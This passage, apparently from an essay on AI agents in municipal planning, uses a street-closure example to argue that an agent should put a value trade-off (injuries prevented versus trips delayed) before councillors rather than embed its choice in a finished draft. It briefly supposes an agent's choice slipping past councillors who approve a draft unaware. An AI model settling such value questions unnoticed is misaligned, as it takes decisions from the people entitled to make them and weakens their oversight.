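In the last row, the agent needs to ask a different kind of question. Suppose it forecasts that closing all 12 streets would prevent three injuries a year and delay 40,000 car trips, while closing five would prevent two injuries and delay 10,000. The larger plan would prevent one more injury but would delay 30,000 more trips. Software can check that subtraction, but not whether preventing the extra injury justifies the extra delays. If the agent prefers the larger plan in nine drafts out of ten, it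 is weighing the two harms consistently, but the city's residents might still weigh them differently.

The agent should give the councillors both plans with this figure and ask them to choose before it writes the recommendation. If it sent them a finished draft to approve, they could accept its choice without noticing that it had made one.
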